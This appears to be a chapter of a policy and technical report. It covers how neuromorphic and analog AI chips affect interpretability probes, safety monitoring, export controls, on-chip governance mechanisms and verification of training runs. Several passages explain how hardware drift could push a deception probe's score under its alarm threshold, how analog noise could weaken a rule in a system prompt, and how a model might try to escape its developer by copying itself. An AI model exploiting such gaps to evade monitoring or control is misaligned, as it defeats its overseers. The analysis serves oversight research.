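The most detailed of these studies, *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), examined groups of neurons in a spiking image network with 11.2 million parameters that classified 72% of its test images correctly. For each neuron, the researchers found the neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same time. The neuron was more likely to fire when more of this group fired together, and the relationship closely resembled the simple nonlinear function in ordinary networks. The neurons carried reliable information about the image's class only when much of the group fired at once, which rarely happened.

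This finding suggests that a probe that averages over all of a spiking network's activity could miss the few moments that matter. The study measured only correlations, and it states that interventions on the groups are still needed to find out what each one does. The experiments covered only image and gesture recognition. None of this work involves language models, deception or hidden objectives.

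### Multiplying with electric currents

Loihi 2 is unusual but digital, so its numbers are exact and engineers can copy them. Analog in-memory computing gives that up. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how easily current flows through it. The devices sit in a grid, and the chip applies one voltage to each row. Each device passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire:

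I_j = V_1 G_1j + V_2 G_2j + … + V_n G_nj

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance where row i meets column j, and I_j is the total current in column j. With 0.2 volts across a conductance of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 3 microamps, and the column wire carries 5 microamps. Every column does this at once, so the grid multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step without moving any weights. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between two devices' conductances.

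*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes three places where errors enter. First, a digital-to-analog converter rounds the inputs when it turns them into voltages. Next, the devices add their own errors, because programming doesn't set a conductance exactly, each reading adds random noise, and the stored values drift over hours and days. Finally, an analog-to-digital converter turns each column's current back into a number. A 6-bit converter has only 64 levels, so it rounds small results coarsely if it covers a wide range and cuts off large results if it covers a narrow one.

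For the devices, the error in the output is:

e = s ΔG u

ΔG is the error in the conductances, u is the input, and s is the scale that relates conductances to weights. All the weights in an array usually share one scale, which is set by the largest weight. A few unusually large weights therefore make the same physical error more harmful to the rest.

In this design, the arrays do only multiplications by fixed weights. The chip does the multiplications inside attention digitally, because their inputs change with every token. It also handles normalisation and the model's first and last layers digitally. Large matrices need several arrays, and digital logic adds up the arrays' results.

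### How much accuracy noise costs

Without correction, the loss of accuracy can be severe. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on resistive memory arrays with 6-bit converters, one day after the arrays were programmed. Its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

One remedy is to train the model to tolerate noise. In the IBM-led project *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) did this with Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Under analog noise, their versions performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The training used billions of tokens, which many companies would rather not pay for.

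Karfakis and Gupta instead change how the weights sit on the array. They multiply the weight matrix by a rotation R before programming it and undo the rotation digitally afterwards:

W x = Rᵀ (R W) x

The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rotation spreads large values across many columns, so no single one forces a coarse scale on the rest. They also rotate the inputs and subtract the inputs' average. This brought Phi-4 back to 72.2%. They then compared their method with IBM's under IBM's noise level:

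| Model | Unmodified | Trained to tolerate noise | Rotated, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Drift adds to the loss over time. In simulations of arrays left for five days without reprogramming, the corrected vision models lost at most 1.7 percentage points, while the unmodified ones collapsed. With the correction, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B lost more than the vision models did.

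Putting attention on analog arrays is harder because the chip has to write new keys and values for each token. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (2026) tested nine language models and found that analog noise raised their average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. Keeping the first few tokens and the most recent ones in digital memory lowered it to 11.95.

That is close to the original, but perplexity averages over all the text, so it can hide a safety problem. A company's rules for a chatbot usually take up many tokens near the start of the context. In a long conversation, most of those tokens would be neither among the first few nor among the recent ones, so they would sit in the noisy part. If the noise weakened one instruction, such as a rule against giving out medical doses, perplexity would hardly change. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would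 be easy to do with the same simulation. The other benchmarks measure knowledge and common sense, so they don't show whether a model still refuses what it should either.

### Reading activations on an analog chip

On an analog chip, software can read activations only where a converter turns electrical currents into numbers. In the designs that Karfakis and Gupta studied, this happens after every multiplication by a weight matrix, and the chip updates the residual stream digitally. Probes, sparse autoencoders and the tuned lens all read the residual stream, so their inputs should still be available. They can't read the separate currents inside an array, but GPU users rarely look at the individual products within a matrix multiplication either.

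The rotation is a trap for the unwary. The numbers that come straight out of the converters describe R y instead of the layer's usual output y, and the value vectors stay rotated all the way through attention. A probe trained on a GPU would give meaningless scores there without producing an error. The fix is simple for someone who knows R, because rotating the probe as well leaves its score unchanged:

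w · y = (R w) · (R y)

The subtracted average only adds a constant. So a chipmaker that wants outsiders to inspect its models would have to publish its transformations along with the weights.

Small random errors from noise should partly cancel out in a probe, because it adds up contributions from thousands of dimensions. Drift doesn't cancel out, because it affects many devices in the same direction. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a deception score exceeds 5, and a transcript scores 5.2 on a GPU. If drift shrank the activations by 10%, the score would be 4.68 and the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm. Chips usually correct for average drift, but the monitor's threshold would still need regular checks against examples with known answers.

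These are all predictions, since no one appears to have published a test of a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector on an analog language model. Researchers could run a first test without an analog chip, because IBM has released the code for its analog models. They could train a deception probe on a digital copy of Phi-3-mini, add realistic noise and drift, and measure how often the probe's classification changes.

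Evaluators also fine-tune models to bring out hidden abilities. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) show that fine-tuning is possible under analog noise for Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. Analog devices have a limited number of settings, so a single update can be too small to register. The researchers therefore accumulated small updates until the total was large enough to write. Noise affects training as well as use, so if fine-tuning on such a chip failed to reveal an ability, the tester couldn't easily tell whether the model lacked it or the training had gone badly. The tester would do better to fine-tune a digital copy.

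### When two chips differ

Unlike GPUs, which compute nearly the same thing when given the same weights, analog chips programmed from the same file differ because each device on a chip misses its target value by a different amount. Karfakis and Gupta repeated their simulations with different random errors, which gives a rough estimate of this variation. Without correction, the standard deviation of the score was 1.6 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and 3.3 for one image classifier. Their method reduced the classifier's standard deviation to 0.2 points, so good engineering can make chips much more alike on average.

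A model can have similar average scores on two chips but answer individual prompts differently. For example, it might score 78% on a benchmark on both chips, but refuse a borderline request on one and accept it on the other. Mixture-of-experts models could be especially sensitive to small errors, which can change which expert the router selects. Noise also makes it impossible to repeat a computation exactly, which would be a problem for proposals to check a training run by repeating part of it.

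A simulation can estimate how chips of a given type usually behave, but it can't predict what one particular chip will do unless someone measures that chip. It also includes only the physics that its programmers thought of. Adrian Thompson's 1996 circuit, evolved to tell two tones apart, shows how much that can leave out. Thompson's genetic algorithm loaded each candidate design onto a real reconfigurable chip instead of simulating it, and scored what the chip did, so evolution could exploit any physical effect that helped. The winning circuit worked less well when Thompson held its unconnected cells at a fixed value. It also did worse when he moved the design to another part of the same chip, but recovered after some further evolution there.

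Someone who had only the circuit diagram would have expected the design to work anywhere. Karfakis and Gupta's arrays are much less exposed to this problem because the engineers know what each array should compute. They can send in a test vector, compare the output with the right answer and treat any difference as error. The risk returns if a developer trains a model on the physical chip and keeps whatever works. Fine-tuning on analog hardware is a mild example, since the added weights can learn to make up for one chip's defects and might do worse on another chip.

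*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, proposing to build a trained network directly into a material, such as a block of glass whose fine structure bends light. A pulse of light would carry the input, its path through the glass would perform the whole computation, and detectors would read only the result. A tester would have no residual stream to save and no layer at which to stop, but could still use black-box evaluation. If the device wrote out its reasoning one token at a time, a monitor could still read that.

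Designers could divide such a device into modules and measure the light passing between them. Wright and colleagues favour modules because they would be easier to make, repair and interpret. But they estimate that most of the energy goes into getting signals in and out, so every additional measurement would reduce the energy savings that justified the device. Developers of looped transformers face a similar choice between efficiency and reasoning that people can read.

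### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term "mortal computation" for systems in which each device needs its own weights, because what the network has learned is lost when the hardware fails. Digital computers use a lot of energy partly because they force every chip to behave identically. A network that learned to use the quirks of its own hardware could save that energy, and Wright and colleagues quote Hinton's view that for a trillion-parameter network running on a few watts, "mortal computation may be the only option". Such a network would need a way to learn on hardware whose exact details nobody knows, but backpropagation, the usual training method, requires an accurate description of the network's computation.

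The weights from such a device would be of little use, because they would produce different behavior in another device. To transfer what the device had learned, its owner would have to train a second device to imitate its answers, a process called distillation, and the copy would be imperfect.

Inspectors take for granted that they can copy a model. If a model were tied to its device, an outside group couldn't download it. A probe trained on one device might fail on another, so researchers would have to train probes for every device they wanted to monitor. They also couldn't back up the model before a risky experiment, so if fine-tuning it to reveal a hidden ability damaged its safety training, nobody could restore the earlier version.

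Testing would resemble the inspection of manufactured goods. If a tester picked 59 devices at random and all passed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the devices would fail. That result would hold only for a while, because heat, radiation and wear would change each device. Wright and colleagues compare retesting the devices to the regular testing of cars, but point out that nobody knows which failures to look for, as mechanics do with cars. They also expect that damage would make it harder to control behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback or unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model.

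Models would be harder to steal because there would be no file to copy. A thief would have to take the device or query it enough to distil the model. A model that tried to escape its developer's control by copying itself to another server would face the same difficulty. The drawback is that an auditor who needs a faithful copy would face it too.

Wright and colleagues, who describe themselves as applied physicists and far from experts on safety, see another possible benefit. Devices with fixed weights couldn't learn much in use or share what they learned, so most learning would happen between generations, when people could check the data and test the new design before manufacturing it. That would avoid much of the trouble continual learning causes for evaluators. But this benefit applies only to hardware whose weights are set in the factory. A mortal computer in Hinton's sense has to learn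 on the device, so evaluators would have to deal with changing weights as well as differences between copies.

Today's analog language models aren't mortal in this sense. Each begins as an ordinary digital file that engineers can load onto any number of chips, inspectors can study, and thieves can steal. A thief with only the chip might also recover the weights fairly well by measuring its conductances. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, the weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits after a day, and digital models often work well with 4-bit weights. Training a model to tolerate noise could help the thief, because the model should also tolerate errors in the stolen copy. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of theft on a language model either.

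### How far these chips are from the frontier

The sizes of the published models make both technologies look more advanced than they are, because the largest models ran on GPUs or in simulation:

| Model | Size | What ran on the new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain | 7 and 76 billion parameters | Nothing reported; trained and run on GPUs |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Nothing; chip savings simulated |
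| Model without matrix multiplication | 370 million | One block on one Loihi 2 chip |
| Phi-4 on analog arrays | 14 billion | Nothing; arrays simulated |
| IBM speech recognition model | 45 million | Analog chips, with some computing done elsewhere |

The last row comes from *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, which describes a real chip with 34 large arrays of phase-change memory. The speech model needed more than 140 million memory devices for its 45 million weights. The chip had no digital cores, so the researchers did some of the remaining steps off the chip. Even simulations were small until recently. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier studies of analog language models stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters.

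Wright and colleagues put the largest programmable analog arrays at about a million parameters each, with fewer than 100 million on any one chip. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need more than 10,000 chips. The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips and up to 128 billion connections between neurons, so about eight such systems could hold a trillion weights at one weight per connection. This rough estimate covers only storage, not whether the system could run such a model well. The glass computer exists only as a rough calculation.

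A fixed-weight chip is closer to market, but it is digital. The startup Taalas has wired the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into a chip that reportedly generates text about ten times as fast as a GPU. Because the chip is digital and the model is published, researchers can study the same model on a GPU. If someone found a dangerous flaw in the weights, though, the owner would probably have to replace the chip.

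Neuromorphic and analog chips will probably reach phones, cars and robots before they run a frontier model, because saving a few watts matters most in those devices. The models on these devices would be small, but they could run without an internet connection. A company that now reads its model's chain of thought on its own servers could then read it only if the device kept a log and sent it back.

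## Export rules and on-chip controls written for digital AI chips

Governments can restrict access to AI chips without knowing about the models that run on them. The United States does this mainly through export controls, which identify restricted chips by their speed. Researchers have also proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, such as having chips report their location. The people who designed the controls and the mechanisms had GPUs in mind. Neuromorphic and analog chips would still give most interpretability tools data to analyze, but they could fall outside a rule that describes restricted chips as digital.

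### How US law measures a chip

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods that need an export licence, and its entry for advanced chips has the number 3A090. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of total processing performance (TPP):

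TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The TPP formula doubles this rate because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Officials add up the results for all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest TPP.

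Nvidia rates its H200 GPU at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the H200 runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. The strictest part of the entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining many slower chips, so the entry also covers slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 comes under the strictest part of the entry if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

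The first version of the entry, from October 2022, lasted a year. It depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with the present approach, so regulators have already had to rewrite the definition once because of a gap involving ordinary GPUs.

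### Licences for China in late 2026

Until January 2026, officials refused licences to send such chips to China by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

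The exporter has to certify that US customers won't wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of the product's US shipments. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entering the country for testing. Officials still presume they will refuse licenses for faster chips and for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

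A new kind of chip couldn't use this easier route, because it is open only to products already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Testing one would also be awkward, because a laboratory can compare an H200's speed and number format with its data sheet, whereas nobody has agreed how to state the bit length of a multiplication done with electric currents.

### Chips that fit the formula badly

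The rule applies to digital accelerators other than GPUs with little difficulty. A note to the entry names tensor processing units (TPUs), neural processors, in-memory processors, programmable logic and custom chips, among others. Google rates its TPU v5p at 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 7,300, so the rule covers it as written. The formula can even cover too much, since it would count the multiplications of Taalas's fixed-weight chip, which can't train anything.

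Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip, is digital too, so a much faster chip of the same kind would meet the definition. But its rating could be misleading, because officials count only the dense rate for chips that process both sparse matrices (with many zeros) and dense ones. This already affects GPUs. Nvidia advertises the H200 as twice as fast on suitable sparse matrices, and counting that speed would give it a TPP of about 31,700, well above the limit for case-by-case review.

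A neuromorphic chip gets much of its advantage from skipping zeros. If one with a TPP of 1,500 can skip two thirds of a model's multiplications, it does as much useful work on that model as an ordinary chip with a TPP of 4,500. Its TPP is still below every performance limit in the entry. The entry also exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for phones, cars and robots.

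Analog chips are harder to classify. The note's mention of in-memory processors seems to include them, but the entry itself requires digital processing units. Most analog designs have some digital units, for steps such as attention. A manufacturer could argue that only those units count, and they might be slow. An official could reply that the technical notes add up performance over "all processing units", without limiting the total to digital ones.

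If the official won, someone would still have to calculate a TPP. Suppose a chip has 200 arrays, each with 512 rows and 512 columns, and can multiply by every weight once every 100 nanoseconds. Each array does 262,144 multiplications at a time, and the whole chip does about 524 trillion per second. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP would be 2 × 524 × 8, or about 8,400. This seems a reasonable way to apply the formula, even though the stored weights have no bit length and the outputs are noisy. A chip that did everything with light and had no digital unit would fall outside the entry on any reading.

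Older entries only partly fill the gap. Entry 4A004 covers neural and optical computers. US regulations define a neural computer as a device that mimics neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. This could describe a neuromorphic chip that learns, but probably not an analog chip that only runs a trained model. To count as an optical computer, a machine must do its logic with directly coupled optical devices, so a photonic chip that keeps converting signals back to electronics might not qualify.

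Entry 4A994 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, also mentions hybrid and analog computers. One part of it covers equipment whose analog-to-digital converters have at least 14 bits of resolution. The analog language models that Karfakis and Gupta simulated used 6-bit converters, so they would fall far below that threshold. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which affect few destinations. The stricter policy for AI chips applies to products under the older computer entries only if they also meet the performance limits in 3A090.

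These gaps should be fairly easy to close. The bureau can change the list by final rule without asking for comments first, so it could delete the word "digital" and add a method for rating analog arrays. But it would need to notice the problem before the chips were in use, and it might not, because the formula would give a neuromorphic chip a low number.

### Features built into the chip

Export rules apply when a chip crosses a border, while hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to keep working afterwards. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that these mechanisms are appealing because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. They also warn that the mechanisms would have to adapt to different chip designs and networks.

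Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Speculative ideas have no clear way to be built. Some of the 20, such as export controls and physical inspection, are already in use. These are the ratings for the main technical ones:

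| Mechanism | What it measures or limits | What it assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Distance from a known server | A secret key that can't leave the chip | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions require R&D |
| Chip registry | Who has each chip | Few manufacturers | Near-term |
| Off-switch tied to a licence | Whether the chip has permission to run | Digital logic the chip can't work without | Requires R&D |
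| On-chip metering | Number of operations | Operations that a circuit can count | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Which code and data the chip used | Exact digital files | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Data exchanged between chips | Training needs large, fast clusters | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it |
| FlexHEG | Everything entering or leaving the chip | Digital traffic through one interface | Requires R&D |
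| Repeating training steps | Whether a logged step gives the logged result | Repeatable arithmetic | Requires R&D |

### Location verification

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than:

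d = c × t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass as one next to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to build and run for several years.

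None of this depends on what the chip computes. A spiking or analog chip would need only a small digital block to hold the key and sign messages, but that block has to be inseparable from the part that does the AI work. On Nvidia's H100, the manufacturer fuses the keys into the GPU. If a photonic computer kept its key on a separate circuit board, a smuggler could leave the board in Singapore and ship the optics to Shanghai.

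Congress may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, according to Legis1. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to set the main requirements. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted.

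Under the bill, the department could accept inspections of the buyer's facility or statements from companies instead of signals from the chip. Rehman objects that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is easy to believe because the method is so simple.

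In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China for the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the package, so US law did not require exported chips to report their location. As introduced, the act took its list of covered chips from 3A090 and related entries, so a chip not covered by the performance formula would not be covered by the tracking requirement either.

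### Identity and permission to run

A registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. It would work for any kind of chip as long as officials know who makes them. Ansari mentions identifying chips with physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into something like a fingerprint. Analog chips have plenty of these differences, which make two chips give different answers but could also help to tell them apart, provided the fingerprint remained recognizable despite drift.

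A licensing system goes further by making the chip depend on a regulator's permission. The chip stores an allowance that runs down with use, and the regulator renews it with a signed message. In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. Another scheme puts thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against known attacks would make them bigger.

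Analog arrays contain little logic to switch off, but security blocks could control their converters. A piece of glass that computes with light would be harder to disable. A regulator could put a lock on the laser or the detectors, but the owner might replace them with ordinary parts.

The politics may be harder than the engineering. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, because few countries would let another government have the power to switch off their computers.

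### Counting operations and attesting to workloads

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use. Engineers added them for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware, so a regulator could not yet rely on them if an owner were dishonest. A more secure meter could in principle work on new hardware too. On an analog chip, it could count the uses of each array and multiply by the array's size. On a spiking chip, it could count spikes, but the total would vary with the input, so nobody could calculate it in advance from the model's dimensions.

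Workload attestation is more ambitious. The chip signs a statement about what it ran, for example that a developer carried out a particular safety test or did not use a banned dataset. It does this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't alter it. The H100 has one, but the implementations Ansari reviewed didn't yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and frontier training uses thousands.

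The chip identifies a file by computing a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. This suits digital weights, but on an analog chip the conductances in the arrays would differ slightly from the loaded file and drift further over time. Hashing the measured conductances wouldn't help, because two readings of the same array would differ slightly and so give unrelated hashes. The signed statement would therefore identify the loaded file accurately but describe the running model only approximately.

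A less intrusive option is for cloud companies to guess the workload from outside. In one study that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power use and network traffic. The classifiers were trained on data from existing data centres, so they would need new training data for a chip whose power use rises and falls with its spikes. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to disguise the workload.

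### Limits on links between chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a regulator could limit the links between chips instead of the chips themselves. One proposal would allow fast links only within a small approved group of chips and keep all other links below 1 gigabyte per second.

New training methods weaken this idea even on ordinary GPUs. INTELLECT-1 was trained across several continents on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If a model with 10 billion parameters were trained this way, sending a complete 16-bit copy of its weights (20 gigabytes) would take 20 seconds at the proposed limit, and the link would be idle more than 99% of the time. It is unclear whether such methods can work for frontier models, but the limit would barely hinder training at this size.

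Existing hardware also complicates rules about the links between chips. Cerebras makes a digital accelerator from an entire silicon wafer, so traffic that would normally pass between dozens of chips stays on one. A rule about links would have to treat such a chip as a cluster.

### A separate guarantee processor

In the design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. This guarantee processor can record the data used in training, estimate the number of operations and block a job that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say strong physical security could take several years. Nobody has yet worked out how much the checking would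 slow the AI chip down.

This may be the most adaptable of the advanced proposals, because the guarantee processor would stay digital even if the chip next to it did not. It could still log every prompt and answer if the other chip computed with currents or light. But if the model learned on that chip, as in Hinton's mortal computation, its new weights would never pass through the interface, so the guarantee processor could not record them. It also couldn't calculate the number of operations from the traffic alone, without information about how the other chip worked.

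### Checking training by doing part of it again

Repeating part of a training run is the mechanism that depends most directly on digital arithmetic. While training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and logs which data it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, loads the saved weights from the start of each, and repeats the logged steps. Write θ for the developer's weights at the end of an interval and θ′ for the inspector's. The interval passes if:

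‖θ′ − θ‖ < δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is a small tolerance. If the developer has faked 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeats 50 at random, a twentieth of the work, has only about a 7% chance of missing all the fakes.

GPUs don't repeat a calculation exactly, because they may add numbers in a different order and round differently, but engineers can control this or allow for it with a tiny tolerance δ. On analog hardware, every step would add fresh noise. If each step adds an independent error of size σ, two honest runs of n steps differ by about σ√(2n). For 100 steps, that is 14 times the error of a single step, and more if training magnifies early differences. The inspector has to raise δ to avoid accusing honest developers, which leaves room to hide, for example, a small amount of forbidden data.

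Shorter intervals would help but would require the developer to save the weights more often. The inspector could also repeat an interval several times and check whether the developer's result falls within the normal spread. This would expose a run that was mostly invented but might miss a small change. If every device had its own weights, the inspector would need the original device.

The problem is hypothetical for now. Developers still train analog language models on GPUs, so an inspector could repeat that training in the usual way. The check would fail only if developers did large-scale training on the analog hardware itself.

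### What proposed treaties rely on

How much such a failure would matter depends on what else an agreement includes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on links between chips, and four include cryptographic proof of training, which also relies on logs that someone can check. Only three include rerunning declared workloads. Most of the proposals also include tracking chips as they leave the factory.

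So the proposals don't depend entirely on repeatable arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if other checks leave doubt, inspectors can shut a facility down by cutting its power, which works on any chip. The more sophisticated checks exist so that permitted work can continue. With analog hardware, an agreement might still be enforceable but would be blunter, since inspectors could confirm more easily that a machine was off than that it was doing something harmless.

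Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as metering and proof of training, are also among the least developed. According to one estimate Ansari cites, on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The hardware itself could change during those five and a half to eight years.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

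An on-chip mechanism works only on chips that have it. Chips made before the rules, or outside them, have to be found some other way. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of enforcement most likely to fail.

Cooling equipment and electricity use can reveal large data centres. Satellite images are reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100 GPUs. In one test, a classifier found every site above that level and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

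These figures depend on power use, and neuromorphic and analog chips are designed mainly to use less power. If a new chip did the same work with a tenth of the energy, a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s would use 1 megawatt and look like a supermarket. A site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A large efficiency gain in digital chips would have the same effect, so inspectors will have to revise these thresholds anyway, but a sudden change of hardware would give them less time to do it.

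Investigators could still use evidence that doesn't depend on how much heat a building gives off, such as sales records and whistleblower reports, but they would need to know which products to look for. Researchers at Epoch AI used public information to trace the owners of 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips.

### If older factories could make capable chips

Tracking chips from the factory is practical because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret factories can't produce frontier AI chips today because the necessary plant is too large and complex.

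That argument is weaker for a chip that doesn't need the finest patterns. An analog in-memory chip may be one, since much of its efficiency comes from keeping the weights in place rather than from smaller transistors. Making it might not require an EUV machine. If the chip held all its weights in its own arrays, it would also need little high-bandwidth memory, so separate controls on that memory would have less effect.

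The US rules are also looser for chips made with older production methods. Performance density counts only the area of silicon made with non-planar transistors, the raised designs that manufacturers adopted for their more advanced chips. A chip made entirely with flat transistors has no such area, so the density tests can't apply to it and only the TPP limit of 4,800 does.

Factories have to presume that a logic chip needs an export licence if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre level or below, or with non-planar transistors. Exceptions include chips that an approved designer vouches for and chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, but a company using an older process might never need approval. A country that made capable chips at home for its own use would not need to import them.

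China has been investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas and another that some domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. In a model of export controls that Ansari also cites, very strict rules can backfire by encouraging the other country to innovate. That would apply to unusual hardware too, because a country that can't buy the best GPUs has more reason to try alternatives.

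Analog chips are a long way from offering one. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 10,000 of today's analog chips. Even if each were as big as a large GPU, they could all be made from a few hundred silicon wafers, and a large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Getting the chips to work together accurately would be a bigger obstacle than producing them.

Such a machine could run a model, but someone would still have to train the model first. As long as training needs GPUs or similar digital accelerators, a government that controls those chips can limit who trains a frontier model, even if it can't control every device that later runs one. Anyone with a stolen or openly published model would avoid that limit, since they would only have to program its weights into the arrays.

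## Legal thresholds that count training operations

Export rules measure how fast a chip can calculate, while compute thresholds measure how many calculations a developer used to train a model. Developers who exceed a threshold take on extra legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law. New hardware might not perform operations that regulators can sensibly count. Better algorithms could also make even an accurate count a poor guide to what a model can do, which is already happening with models trained on ordinary hardware.

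### Three laws and two numbers

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

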